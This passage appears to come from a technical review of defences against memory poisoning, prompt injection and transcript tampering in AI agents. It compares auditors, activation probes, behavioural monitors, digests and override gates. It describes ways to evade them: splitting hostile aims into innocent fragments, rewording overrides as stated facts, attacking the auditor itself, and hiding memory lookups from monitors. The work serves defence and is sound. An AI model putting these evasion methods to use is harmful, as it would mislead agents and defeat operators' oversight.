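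Some models may not have an internal mark that sets their own messages apart. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked for one in 25 open-weight models and found it in 13. An operator would have to test a model for the mark before relying on it, and only the provider can test a closed model, because nobody else has access to the activations.

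## Separate detectors that read the transcript or the model's internal state

An agent that has read a tampered transcript is poorly suited to detect the tampering. An operator can instead use a separate detector, which doesn't have to be a language model or read the text. Researchers have tested three main kinds.

| Detector | What it examines | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier or auditing model | The wording of messages, tool results or memories | The transcript |
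| Activation probe | The numbers inside the model as it reads the transcript | The model's weights, or the provider's help |
| Behavioural monitor | Which tools the agent called and in what order | The log of tool calls |

An operator who uses a closed model through an API has the transcript and usually the tool log, so they can run text auditors and behavioural monitors without the provider's help. Only the provider can run a probe on the model's activations.

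### Auditors and the fragments they miss

*Text classifiers* range from simple programs that score a passage by the words it contains to large language models that read the passage and classify it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for memory. When the agent retrieves stored entries, the software passes them to an auditing model, either GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor returns a cleaned set, and only that set reaches the agent.

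This kind of detection works best when a single entry is hostile on its own, so attackers have a reason to split the message. In *Salami Attack* (2026), Lin, Huang and colleagues attacked the open-source agent OpenClaw by dividing a hostile aim into several memories that each looked innocent. According to Giovanny and colleagues, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time. It succeeded in 77.1% of cases with groups of six fragments and 43.8% with pairs. It still worked in 56.3% of cases when the memory also held a hundred harmless distractors.

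A language-model auditor reduced this attack's success rate by 3.7%, and a memory guard reduced it by 14.9%. They reduced the success of attacks that did not depend on combining fragments by 75% to 100%. Whether the two small figures are percentage points or proportions, an attack that succeeds 75% of the time without a defense would still succeed more than 70% of the time with the auditor and more than 60% with the guard.

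Each fragment is harmless by itself, so the auditor is not misreading it. The harm appears only when the agent retrieves several fragments together. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) calls this a structural blind spot of any check that runs when the agent saves a record.

*MemForm* found a similar pattern with different attacks. A language-model judge lowered average attack success by 1.3 percentage points, to 57.5%. A-MemGuard's consensus check lowered it by 8.2 points, although Wei and colleagues report reductions of over 95% in their own tests. Some of the *MemForm* attacks change which experiences the agent keeps or the order in which it merges them, so there may be no false sentence for a judge to find.

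The tone of hostile text also affects whether a detector catches it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four existing defences against prompt injection, first as published and then after retraining or adapting them to memory poisoning. Both versions missed some attacks because they could not recognise hostile text that looked like legitimate content. Giovanny and colleagues cite *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) for the same weakness, that text phrased as a description instead of a command gets past a generic filter and still influences the agent once stored.

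*SAFE-Mem* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports better results for auditors. The best defence that judged content cut attack success from 26.7% to 13.1% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 49.8% to 27.3% with GPT-4o mini. But such defences can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, A-MemGuard lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 50.2% to 38.1%.

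### Reading exposure from the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight open-weight models that performed AgentDojo tasks. Each time the agent was about to reply, they recorded the activations near the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. The probe then computed:

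p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers trained p to be high when the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it, and low otherwise.

They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen exposed moment a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. It covers all alarm thresholds, so it doesn't show what share of attacks a probe catches at any particular threshold. For example, the detector of unusual memories in *MEMSAD* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.914 against one attack, but caught it only 40% of the time at the threshold the researchers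 used.

Dong and colleagues trained on eight combinations of application, attack and system prompt, then tested on 16 combinations that shared none of these with the training set. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, and was 0.977 for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test itself for each model. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), probes for poisoned memories had comparable scores of 0.83 to 0.99 on six open-weight models, depending on the model and the type of probe.

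The agents often obeyed the hostile instruction even though a probe could detect it in their activations. Dong and colleagues call this the *knowledge–action gap* and built a defence that uses the probe. When the probe's output exceeds 0.5, the software prefills the start of the model's reasoning with a short warning about injection, written by the operator, and does so again on the next three turns. On the hardest AgentDojo settings, this reduced attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B's success on ordinary tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%, or to 82.4% when the warning appeared on every turn.

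Probes may also be usable with closed models. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reread transcripts from the other models in the study and applied its probe to the activations this produced. The probe did about as well as each model's own probe. An operator could therefore have a small open-weight model read a closed agent's transcript, though the researchers tried this only on transcripts from open-weight models.

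### What the probes had learned

A high AUROC does not show which feature of the examples the probe relies on. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated Dong and colleagues' method on six open-weight models and compared the probes with a classifier that had no access to the model or the words. The classifier's inputs were seven simple facts, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output, and its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98.

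It could score this well because researchers usually take the clean examples from other moments in the same attacked runs. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer, so position and length are almost enough to identify an injection. Dong and colleagues knew that probes can learn shortcuts, and they showed that the gap between training and test scores shrank as they added data. But that comparison can't detect a shortcut that is present in both sets.

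Kale and Vishwanath's fairer comparison uses a *clean twin*, which is the same moment of the same task without the injection. Against clean twins, the standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. That is still above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probe was responding at least partly to the injection. But at the default threshold, it also flagged most of the twins. The researchers then trained a second probe on examples that included clean twins and harmless look-alikes. The table gives the median share of harmless items that each probe flagged in applications that appeared in its training data.

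| Harmless item | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

A probe usually works as a first filter, and a slower model checks whatever it flags. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the workload for a million tool outputs, 1% of which contained attacks. The standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check, and the improved one would send 74,000. At one second per output, the second check would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the improved one.

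Setting the threshold carefully reduces much of this difference. If it flags only 1% of normal tool outputs in the application being protected, most clean twins score below it. At that setting, in applications absent from both probes' training data, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the improved probe caught 74%, with similar false-alarm rates. The matched examples help most when an operator uses the default threshold.

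### Judging the agent by what it did

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tests a behavioural monitor on an attack that spans several sessions. The agent reads a hostile document and stores a rule from it. In a later session, it looks up the rule and emails information to the attacker. The monitor received only the names, order and times of the tool calls, so Leong could also test it on agents using closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

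In the offline test, a rule that checked whether the agent consulted memory before it sent an email gave an AUROC of 0.956, and a classifier with 19 features reached 0.99. All 2,520 runs contained an attack, and the negative examples were attacks that had failed, so the test included no ordinary sessions. The classifier had therefore learned only to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The runs also produced only 22 distinct combinations of features, and a plain lookup table did just as well as the classifier.

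Leong then ran harmless tasks on 13 models. The monitor flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of the runs, including every run in which the agent consulted memory and then sent an email. An assistant does this when asked to email a colleague whose address it has stored. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real.

Checking the recipient as well did not solve the problem. A rule against unfamiliar addresses flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two checks together still flagged 45%. Leong withdrew an earlier version's recommendation to use the monitor as a first filter. The attack needs the sequence of calls to work, but the sequence does not indicate whether anyone means harm.

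### Ten thousand alarms for ninety attacks

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Let π be the share of sessions with tampering, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is:

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In a hypothetical service, 100 of one million sessions have been tampered with. A detector that catches 90% of the tampered sessions and has a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one clean session in 11,000.

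Whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the software does with them.

| Response | Cost of the false alarms | Effect on the 90 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 9,999 honest users lose a session or a task | The attack stops |
| Escalate | 9,999 extra checks, with a delay for each | The attack stops if the second check also catches it |
| Log and continue | Storage, and time for whoever reads the log | The attack goes ahead, but the operator can trace and repair it |

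The other ten attacks get through whichever response the operator chooses.

People would need about 840 hours to review all 10,089 alarms at five minutes each. Sending the alarms to a second detector first can quickly reduce the number to review. If the second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so 45% are real. Two detectors that read the same text will probably share many mistakes, however, which would make that percentage lower.

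Logging makes more sense for memory than for a live conversation. A poisoned memory entry may sit unused for weeks, which gives a reviewer time to remove it. In a live session, the agent may have sent a payment before anyone opens the log. Dong and colleagues' injected warning is less disruptive than blocking, because the agent still attempts the user's task after a false alarm.

### Keeping a detector running

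An auditing model adds a model call for every turn or retrieval it checks. Kale and Vishwanath put the delay at around a second per item. A probe needs far less computation because it reuses activations the agent's model has already computed. They report that AI companies have cut the cost of monitoring for other risks by more than a factor of ten by placing probes in front of larger classifiers, and that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

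Probes need more maintenance, though. A probe's weights apply to one layer of one model, and the most informative layer varies a great deal, so a new model needs a new probe and a new threshold. Dong and colleagues found the most informative layer at layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Fitting the probe is quick, and 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909 on Qwen3-8B. Gathering the examples takes longer. Kale and Vishwanath used about 170 GPU hours to run their six agents and extract the activations.

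A text filter can stay in place when the agent's model changes, but its threshold may work poorly in another product. Kale and Vishwanath's word-based filter caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications with the threshold from its training applications. Their improved probe caught 82% under the same conditions. The false-positive rate is also hard to guarantee. Deshmukh and Das write in *MemShield* that no earlier defence for agent memory offers a limit on false positives that still holds after a change of model.

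Another weakness of an auditing model is that it reads the same hostile text as the agent. An attacker can address the auditor directly or write something that persuades both. Giovanny and colleagues point out that using a model to decide whether contaminated text is safe exposes the detector to the same attack. Using a different model for the audit helps only if the attack does not work on that model too. A word-counting classifier, a probe or a monitor of tool calls has no instructions to override, though an attacker can still look for inputs that it scores as harmless.

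### Attackers who know about the detector

Few of these studies let an attacker try to evade the detector. Dong and colleagues ran two tests of this general kind on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B. In one, a language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text and saved the versions that fooled the agent. In the other, the injected text included a request that the model not represent the danger internally. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.956 or above in both tests.

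That is good evidence that text which is better at fooling the agent is not automatically harder for a probe to detect. But neither method used the probe's score, so, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how well the probe would detect an attacker who optimises against it. Kale and Vishwanath cite work by Bailey and colleagues (2026) in which attackers found inputs that made a model's activations look harmless to a monitor, but did not test their own probes this way. An attacker with the weights of an open model could presumably train a copy of the probe and practise on it. This would be harder against a closed model whose provider keeps the weights and the probe private.

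Research on text auditors has gone further, with attacks that assume an auditor from the start, such as Lin and colleagues' fragments. In *MAFIA* (2026), the attacker can only send queries, and a language model screens each one and rejects any with harmful signals. The planted record must also be retrieved ahead of thousands of harmless ones. The SENTINEL filter, which looks for forged records of past checks, had already failed against an attacker who reworded the forgeries.

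Behavioural monitors are harder to evade in one respect, because an attack may depend on a step they record. If the attacker's address exists only in the agent's memory, the agent has to look it up before sending anything there, so the attacker can't remove the lookup without breaking the attack. But many frameworks insert relevant memories into the context automatically, with no tool call to record. With GPT-4.1, Leong's monitor flagged 39 of 39 attacks when the agent fetched the memory itself and none of 57 when the framework supplied it. The operator can fix this by logging the framework's own retrievals, which standard monitoring tools already support, but the monitor would still raise false alarms on ordinary emails.

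### What a detector can do without a key

Despite these errors, a detector can be useful where a cryptographic check is impossible. It needs no keys, so an operator can run one on transcripts that predate the use of tags, or on an agent whose vendor doesn't provide tags.

A detector can also flag content that was already hostile when the software first recorded it. Every attack in Dong and colleagues' study entered through a normal tool result, and the probes usually ranked those moments above clean ones. Cryptographic protection also depends on every write passing through it. In the *MEMSAD* tests, a watermark on approved memories caught every attack in simulation, but it failed without warning when the agent's automatic storage bypassed the step that checked the watermark. A detector that reads memories on retrieval can check them regardless of how they were stored.

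Detectors can also help with repair. *MemAudit* (2026) examines an agent's memory after poisoning, tracing which entries caused the bad behaviour and looking for anomalies in how entries relate to one another. An operator with signed records could use the audit to find the hostile entry and its signature to identify which writer let it in.

There is much less evidence on edits to the history itself. Dong and colleagues trained their probes to detect injected instructions in the latest tool result, Lin and colleagues planted memories, and Leong looked for a lookup followed by an email. None of them tested an ordinary fact changed in an earlier turn, such as the weather agent's temperature. Such an edit would contain no instruction for a probe to detect and would give a behavioural monitor no unusual sequence of calls to flag.

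## A test of integrity checks and detectors on the same attacks

Researchers have mostly tested each protection on attacks they chose themselves, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny and colleagues built a common test, or *harness*, and used it to test eight families of defence. They also tried to prove which attacks the software around a model can detect at all. Most of the defences compare bytes or look for suspicious wording. Only one clearly relies on a trained model's judgement, so the study is much more informative about integrity checks than about learned detection.

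### Three layers of attack

The classification depends on which part of the context an attacker has to change.

| Layer | What the attacker changes | Example in the weather agent | Check in the tested software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Earlier turns in the saved history | The stored reading of 15 degrees becomes 35 | Compares the history with a saved digest |
| Content | Documents, tool results or cited sources that arrive with the current prompt | A forged forecast carries the weather service's name | Compares each item's source and role with a registry |
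| Instruction | Directives in the current prompt | A message orders the model to treat 35 as the true temperature | Filters text that looks like an override |

An attack belongs to a layer if locking only that layer would make the attack fail on every model. An *atomic* attack works through one change to one layer in one turn. A *composite* attack needs several fragments, none of which works by itself.

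An attacker can insert the same false claim at different layers. If the attacker writes the forged forecast into the saved history instead of sending it with the prompt, it becomes a storage attack, and a different check has to catch it.

The attacks come from a companion study, *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026), which presented each of ten false claims about arithmetic, physics, history, chemistry and geography in five ways. The table gives *adoption*, the share of later turns in which the model affirmed the claim or built on it, when no defence was used.

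| How the claim reached the model | Layer | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own earlier answer | Storage | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| As a chain of reasoning credited to the model | Storage | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| As a paper cited by the user | Content | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| As a retrieved expert source | Content | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| As an order to accept the claim | Instruction | 94.0% | 84.2% |

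A third model, GPT-5.4 Mini, never adopted a claim in 5,500 turns. But the larger GPT-5.4 gave the false answer to an arithmetic question in a much shorter version of the test, so the model family isn't completely immune.

Rewriting the history was the least effective attack here, but an agent's transcript may be more vulnerable to it than these figures suggest. Most of the claims contradict facts that models learned in training, such as the sum of one and one, but a model can't use its training to check a claim about today's temperature.

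### Which parts have to be honest

The attacker in Giovanny and colleagues' threat model can write to at least one of the three parts and knows how the defence works. The attacker cannot reach the model's weights, the keys, the stored digests, the registry of expected sources or the saved copy of the last clean history. They also assume that the scaffold, which they call the orchestrator, can be trusted.

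When a digest does not match, the software discards the history and restores the last clean version, so it needs a complete copy that the attacker can't change. An operator who has such a copy could load it every time and skip the digest. This is close to Microsoft's first remedy for chatbots, which was to keep the history on the server.

The stored digest needs the same protection. When the attacker replaced both the history and its digest, the check detected none of 20 attacks.

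### What the lemmas and the coverage theorem prove

Three lemmas support the main theorem.

- **A digest detects every change to the stored history and never flags an unchanged one.** The argument is strong, but this is the standard property of a collision-resistant hash function applied to a transcript.
- **Integrity is not truth.** A digest matches just as well when the saved statement is false. This argument is strong too.
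- **The storage and content checks do not depend on the model.** Neither check reads anything the model produces, so both give the same result with any model. This follows directly from how the checks work.

The *coverage theorem* states that the software blocks every atomic attack on the storage and content layers, and that each check ignores attacks on the other layers. The argument has four steps:

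1. The three parts make up the whole context, so every atomic attack belongs to one of the three layers.
2. A storage attack changes the saved bytes, and the digest detects it. Attacks on the other layers leave those bytes alone.
3. The content check flags an item if its record is missing, if the record does not match the registry, or if the item claims a role it does not have. It reads only these records, so it ignores the other layers.
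4. For the instruction layer, the software can reduce the damage, but the theorem does not promise detection.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 2 is as strong as the first lemma. Step 3 proves less than the theorem's wording suggests, because it covers only forgeries that are visible in the records. If an attacker takes over a registered website, its hostile pages have correct records and pass the check. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but it makes the content half of the theorem nearly circular, since the theorem then covers only the forgeries that the check is designed to catch.

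### Detecting overrides without false alarms

Giovanny and colleagues also argue that no software outside the model can detect instruction overrides without flagging some legitimate instructions. They call this claim informal, and their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a detector catches overrides and never flags a legitimate instruction.
2. Take two prompts that differ in wording but always have the same effect on the model.
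3. A detector that does not consult the model cannot separate them.
4. A detector that does consult the model has to run the suspicious prompt, which exposes the detector to the attack. Running a cleaned version does not settle whether the original was hostile.
5. No detector of this kind can therefore exist.

Steps 3 and 4 are both weak. The two prompts have different wording, which a detector can read. If they have the same effect, there is no obvious reason to treat them differently. The argument needs a hostile prompt and a harmless one that look the same.

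As for step 4, a detector can run the attack somewhere it does no damage. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instructs a separate model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the string is missing from the reply, the model has probably obeyed something in the text, and the detector raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues trained this model to be easier to hijack, which makes it more sensitive. The false-positive rate was close to zero in all experiments, and the detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It did less well when the attacker's task was the same as the application's own. These results don't refute the claim, because the errors were not exactly zero, but they show that an attack does not automatically defeat a detector exposed to it.

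Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give a better version of the argument. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The approval may be real or invented by the sender, but the agent receives the same text either way, so it pays with the same probability q. The attack therefore succeeds with probability q, and the agent refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − q. These two error rates add up to one, so no policy can bring both to zero.

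Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that their proof does not show that such pairs always exist, because their existence depends on what the agent can verify. For example, if department heads signed their approvals, the agent could distinguish the two cases. The problem is therefore missing evidence, and better provenance can reduce it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a fully formal result, though for a more artificial situation. It uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a long computation to open. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, the paper constructs a model and a source of hostile prompts that a filter much faster than the model cannot distinguish from the harmless ones. The filter fails because only the model has time to open the puzzle. The proof assumes that such puzzles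 exist, and it shows only that some models have this weakness, not that ordinary overrides are undetectable on ordinary models.

### Why fragments pass every check

The *composition theorem* describes a limit of the coverage theorem. Suppose an attacker splits a false claim into fragments. Each fragment has a genuine source or fits the saved history, none looks like a command, and none convinces the model on its own. The software examines the fragments one at a time, so no check flags the attack.

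This is true by construction, because the attacker picks fragments that pass every check. Only an experiment can show whether the fragments together change the model's answer, and Giovanny and colleagues treat that as a separate question.

### Design of the harness

Before each model call, the harness passes the conversation to the defence under test. The defence returns a verdict, a restored version of the conversation if it has one, and a log. Each full session has 15 turns. The first four establish the true facts, the attack occurs at turn five, and the last ten show whether the model still keeps to the facts.

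The study used 3,249 sessions and models from three families, relying mainly on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air. It used GPT-5.4 Mini only in detection tests because that model had adopted none of the false claims even without a defence. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether each reply accepted the false claim. Two people checked 440 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.3% and 95.0% of them.

The researchers fixed their claims, sample sizes and pass marks before the main runs. They added the tests of override gates on 9 August 2026 and a test of a guard model the next day. They label the gate results exploratory. They also strengthened the composite attacks partway through the study.

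Three of the eight families are cryptographic: a plain digest, signed changes in the style of Saidi's MutMem, and a digest with a separate ledger in the style of Jin and colleagues. The researchers simulated the ledger's protected hardware. Four are older defences against prompt injection:

- **Delimiters** mark where outside text begins and ends.
- **Sandwich prevention** repeats the original task after the outside text.
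- **Instructional prevention** warns the model that somebody may try to change its task.
- **Known-answer detection** is the secret-string test that DataSentinel improves on.

The eighth family has three gates for overrides. The simplest looks for patterns and gives a fixed refusal. *Channel separation* removes the formatting that makes outside text look like a command and passes the rest to the model as data. *Gated refusal* refuses only outside content that is framed as an instruction.

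| Defence | Changed histories flagged | Overrides flagged | Untouched sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Signed changes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Digest with ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Delimiters | 10% | 100% | 45% |
| Sandwich prevention | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Instructional prevention | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Known-answer detection | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed refusal | Not tested | 100% | 40% |
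| Channel separation | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Gated refusal | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

### Perfect detection of changes to the history

In a larger test, the plain digest detected all 126 changes to the stored history with Gemini and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It raised no alarm in 600 sessions with an untouched history. The researchers chose 126 changes per model because a perfect score at that size puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval just above their pass mark of 97%.

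The test mainly shows that the code works. The statistics add little, because a correctly programmed digest has to detect a changed byte. In the companion study, Giovanny and colleagues described the same result as "expected by construction", since their software both made the change and checked for it. The second model adds no independent evidence, because the result doesn't depend on the model, by the third lemma.

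Half of the 126 changes also barely attacked the history. In the version based on a chain of reasoning, the software replaced the model's correct answer with another correct answer, and the false reasoning appeared only in the user's next question. The digest flagged the harmless edit, but the attack itself was in the prompt. By the paper's definition, this looks more like an instruction attack than a storage attack.

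Detection also made little difference to the models' answers. GLM adopted the claim from the falsified history on 2.7% of turns with the digest and 2.5% without it. Gemini's rates were 0% and 0.1%. The models rarely adopted the claim even without the digest, so the defence had almost nothing to prevent. The next question also repeated the false claim, even after the software had restored the history.

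GLM's low rates may partly be noise from the judge. In sessions with no false claim, the judge recorded adoption on up to 5.5% of GLM's turns, so differences of a few percentage points for this model mean very little.

The harness was supposed to help engineers choose between integrity checks, but the three cryptographic designs got identical scores. None of the five attacks rolls the history back to an older copy. Jin and colleagues' ledger is designed to prevent such a rollback, and a plain digest could miss it. A rollback test would be much more useful to engineers than another 126 edits.

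A smaller experiment simulated one agent passing its memory to another. The digest check detected all 20 changes made during the transfer and all 20 made in the destination's store, with no false alarms on unaltered transfers. The check works only if the digest is sent with the memory.

The median increase in time per turn was 11.6% for Gemini and 13.8% for GLM, above the preregistered limit of 5% and well above the overheads that Jin and colleagues reported. Hashing takes microseconds, so it can't account for an extra half-second or more. The researchers measured the time without the check by sending the same prompts again, and the providers may have answered faster the second time because they had cached the prompts.

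### False alarms from ordinary words

The four older defences flagged between 35% and 50% of untouched sessions. Giovanny and colleagues attribute this to the filters looking for words, such as "peer-reviewed", that also appear in harmless conversation. Each percentage comes from only 20 sessions, so the true rate for known-answer detection, for example, could be from about 30% to 70%.

These are probably not the false-positive rates of the defences as their inventors designed them. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), the source of all four, delimiters and the sandwich and instructional methods change the prompt and never flag anything. Known-answer detection does flag text, but it uses a language model's response rather than a list of words. With GPT-4, it flagged 0% to 7% of clean texts, depending on the task, compared with 50% of sessions in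 the harness.

In the harness, all four defences also flagged exactly 10% of changed histories and 100% of overrides. Methods this different would probably not match so closely unless they shared a word filter. The 35% to 50% range is good evidence that this kind of filter raises too many alarms, but it is weak evidence about known-answer detection with a real model, and even weaker evidence about trained classifiers.

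The older defences flagged every override, but these versions only reported the attack, so the model still abandoned its original task in 88% to 97% of cases. Giovanny and colleagues argue that the model is misdirected less when a defence has better coverage, but they found only a loose correlation (−0.508) across seven defences. The model rarely abandoned its task when the history was changed, whether or not the defence detected the change.

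### Override gates and reworded attacks

The gates did reduce how often the models adopted claims that arrived as orders. In the companion study, the same kind of attack succeeded on 94.0% of turns for Gemini and 84.2% for GLM without a defence. With channel separation, Gemini adopted none of these claims, and GLM adopted them on 1.2% of turns. With gated refusal, the rates were 0% and 0.9%.

Neither gate flagged any of its 40 harmless sessions, some of which were written to contain words that resemble an override. With so few sessions, this result is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 7.5%. The fixed refusal let through almost as few attacks, with adoption of 2.4%, but it blocked about a third of ordinary turns and every harmless turn with override-like wording.

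The researchers then removed the brackets and commanding words from the attack and stated the false claim as an accepted fact. They tested this version on Gemini in 20 sessions per condition.

| Defence | Adoption with the original wording | Adoption after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% (companion study) | 48.6% |
| Channel separation | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| Gated refusal | 0.0% | 47.7% |

Rewording the attacks made them weaker, but neither gate caught any of them. The gates were certain to fail, because the researchers had confirmed in advance that the new text would not trigger either one. The experiment's new finding is that the reworded text still worked on the model about half the time.

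This result also casts doubt on the description of the gates as "provenance-gated", because wording would not affect a gate that relied only on where text came from. These gates evidently need both an outside source and a recognisable form, so they are partly pattern matchers. The harness's version of channel separation also has no trained component, although it imitates StruQ, which fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in data.

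### Results on outside test material

To test whether the harness worked on attacks other than its own, Giovanny and colleagues adapted material from three other projects. The most striking result came from PoisonedRAG, which plants hostile passages in the documents a model searches. Seven of 10 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with all three checks active, though with only 10 cases the true success rate against the checks could still be as high as 28%.

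The software stopped these attacks because the passages had no provenance records. Checking for records would help an operator whose documents all come from a known set of sources. It would not help if the attacker edited a document in a registered source, and an agent that browses the open web can't register every honest page in advance. In separate tests, the content check flagged 60 of 60 forged records and 60 of 60 forged role tags, with no alarms on 120 harmless items, but those items all had valid records, so the tests did not measure how often it would flag honest pages without them.

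For the second set, the researchers wrote 35 cases using the published method of MemSecBench, a memory-poisoning benchmark that was not itself public. Adoption fell from 27 cases without a defence to 13 with the digest and 10 with the ledger. Each defence flagged 21 cases, so the difference of three is probably chance. On eight scenarios from AgentDojo, two attacks succeeded without a defence and three with the digest. Eight scenarios are too few to show whether the digest helped or hurt.

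### Composite attacks

No check flagged any of the 120 sessions with composite attacks, as the composition theorem requires. The attacks had a moderate effect on the models. Gemini adopted a false claim on 19.5% of turns when it was split into three fragments, 30.0% with six fragments and 34.1% with ten. GLM's rate with six fragments was 17.7%.

The other composite attack, modelled on FARMA, used forged records of earlier reasoning and never succeeded on either model. Karamchandani and colleagues had reached a 100% success rate with some agents, but their forged records were about whether the agent had already done a safety check. A model can use its training to reject a false claim about chemistry, but its training can't show whether it validated a patient's data yesterday.

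None of these rates reached the 50% threshold the researchers had set for a behavioural effect. Their experiment confirms that the checks miss composite attacks, but most of the evidence that such attacks can do serious harm comes from other studies, including Lin and colleagues' work on fragmented memories.

### The missing trained detectors

Only one defence, a guard model, clearly uses a model's judgement. It reads each directive and intervenes when its confidence reaches 80%. On Gemini, it caught 103 of the 220 turns that carried an override (46.8%). It flagged 4.5% of harmless turns with override-like wording and none of the ordinary turns. Its balanced accuracy across the override turns and the harmless override-like turns was about 71%.

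Gemini adopted the claim on 12.6% of turns where the guard intervened and the software removed the directive, compared with 21.4% of turns where the guard did not intervene. Giovanny and colleagues describe this as a 41% reduction, but the guard itself determined which turns fell into each group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also did not test the guard on the reworded attack, which was the most important missing trial because a model that processes meaning might catch what the pattern-based gates could not.

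The harness included no classifier trained specifically to detect injections, no activation probe like those of Dong and colleagues, and no test of self-recognition. The researchers ask the model in turn eight of every session whether it originally produced the false reasoning, but they report no separate results for that question. Their finding that pattern matching causes many false alarms therefore doesn't extend to learned detection in general.

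A broader comparison is feasible. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long contexts, tests DataSentinel, Prompt Guard and several other trained detectors. It also classes delimiters, the sandwich method and the instructional method as prevention rather than detection.

Trained classifiers might still have done badly on the harder attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that differed only in one clause, and one version of the clause claimed an authority that the user had not granted. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.43 and 0.59, close to guessing. They were given only the email, without the user's instructions needed to check the claim. An operator who uses such a classifier would have to include those instructions in its input or verify the authority separately.

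The researchers also tested their own software in their own harness, with their own versions of the rival defences. This matters for the ranking, because their versions of the older defences differ so much from the originals. It doesn't make the digest results suspect, since anyone can check the mathematics. The researchers have published the code and the attack texts, and any defence that fits the harness's single interface can run on the same attacks. Other teams could add the original known-answer detector, a probe or a rollback attack without building a new test.
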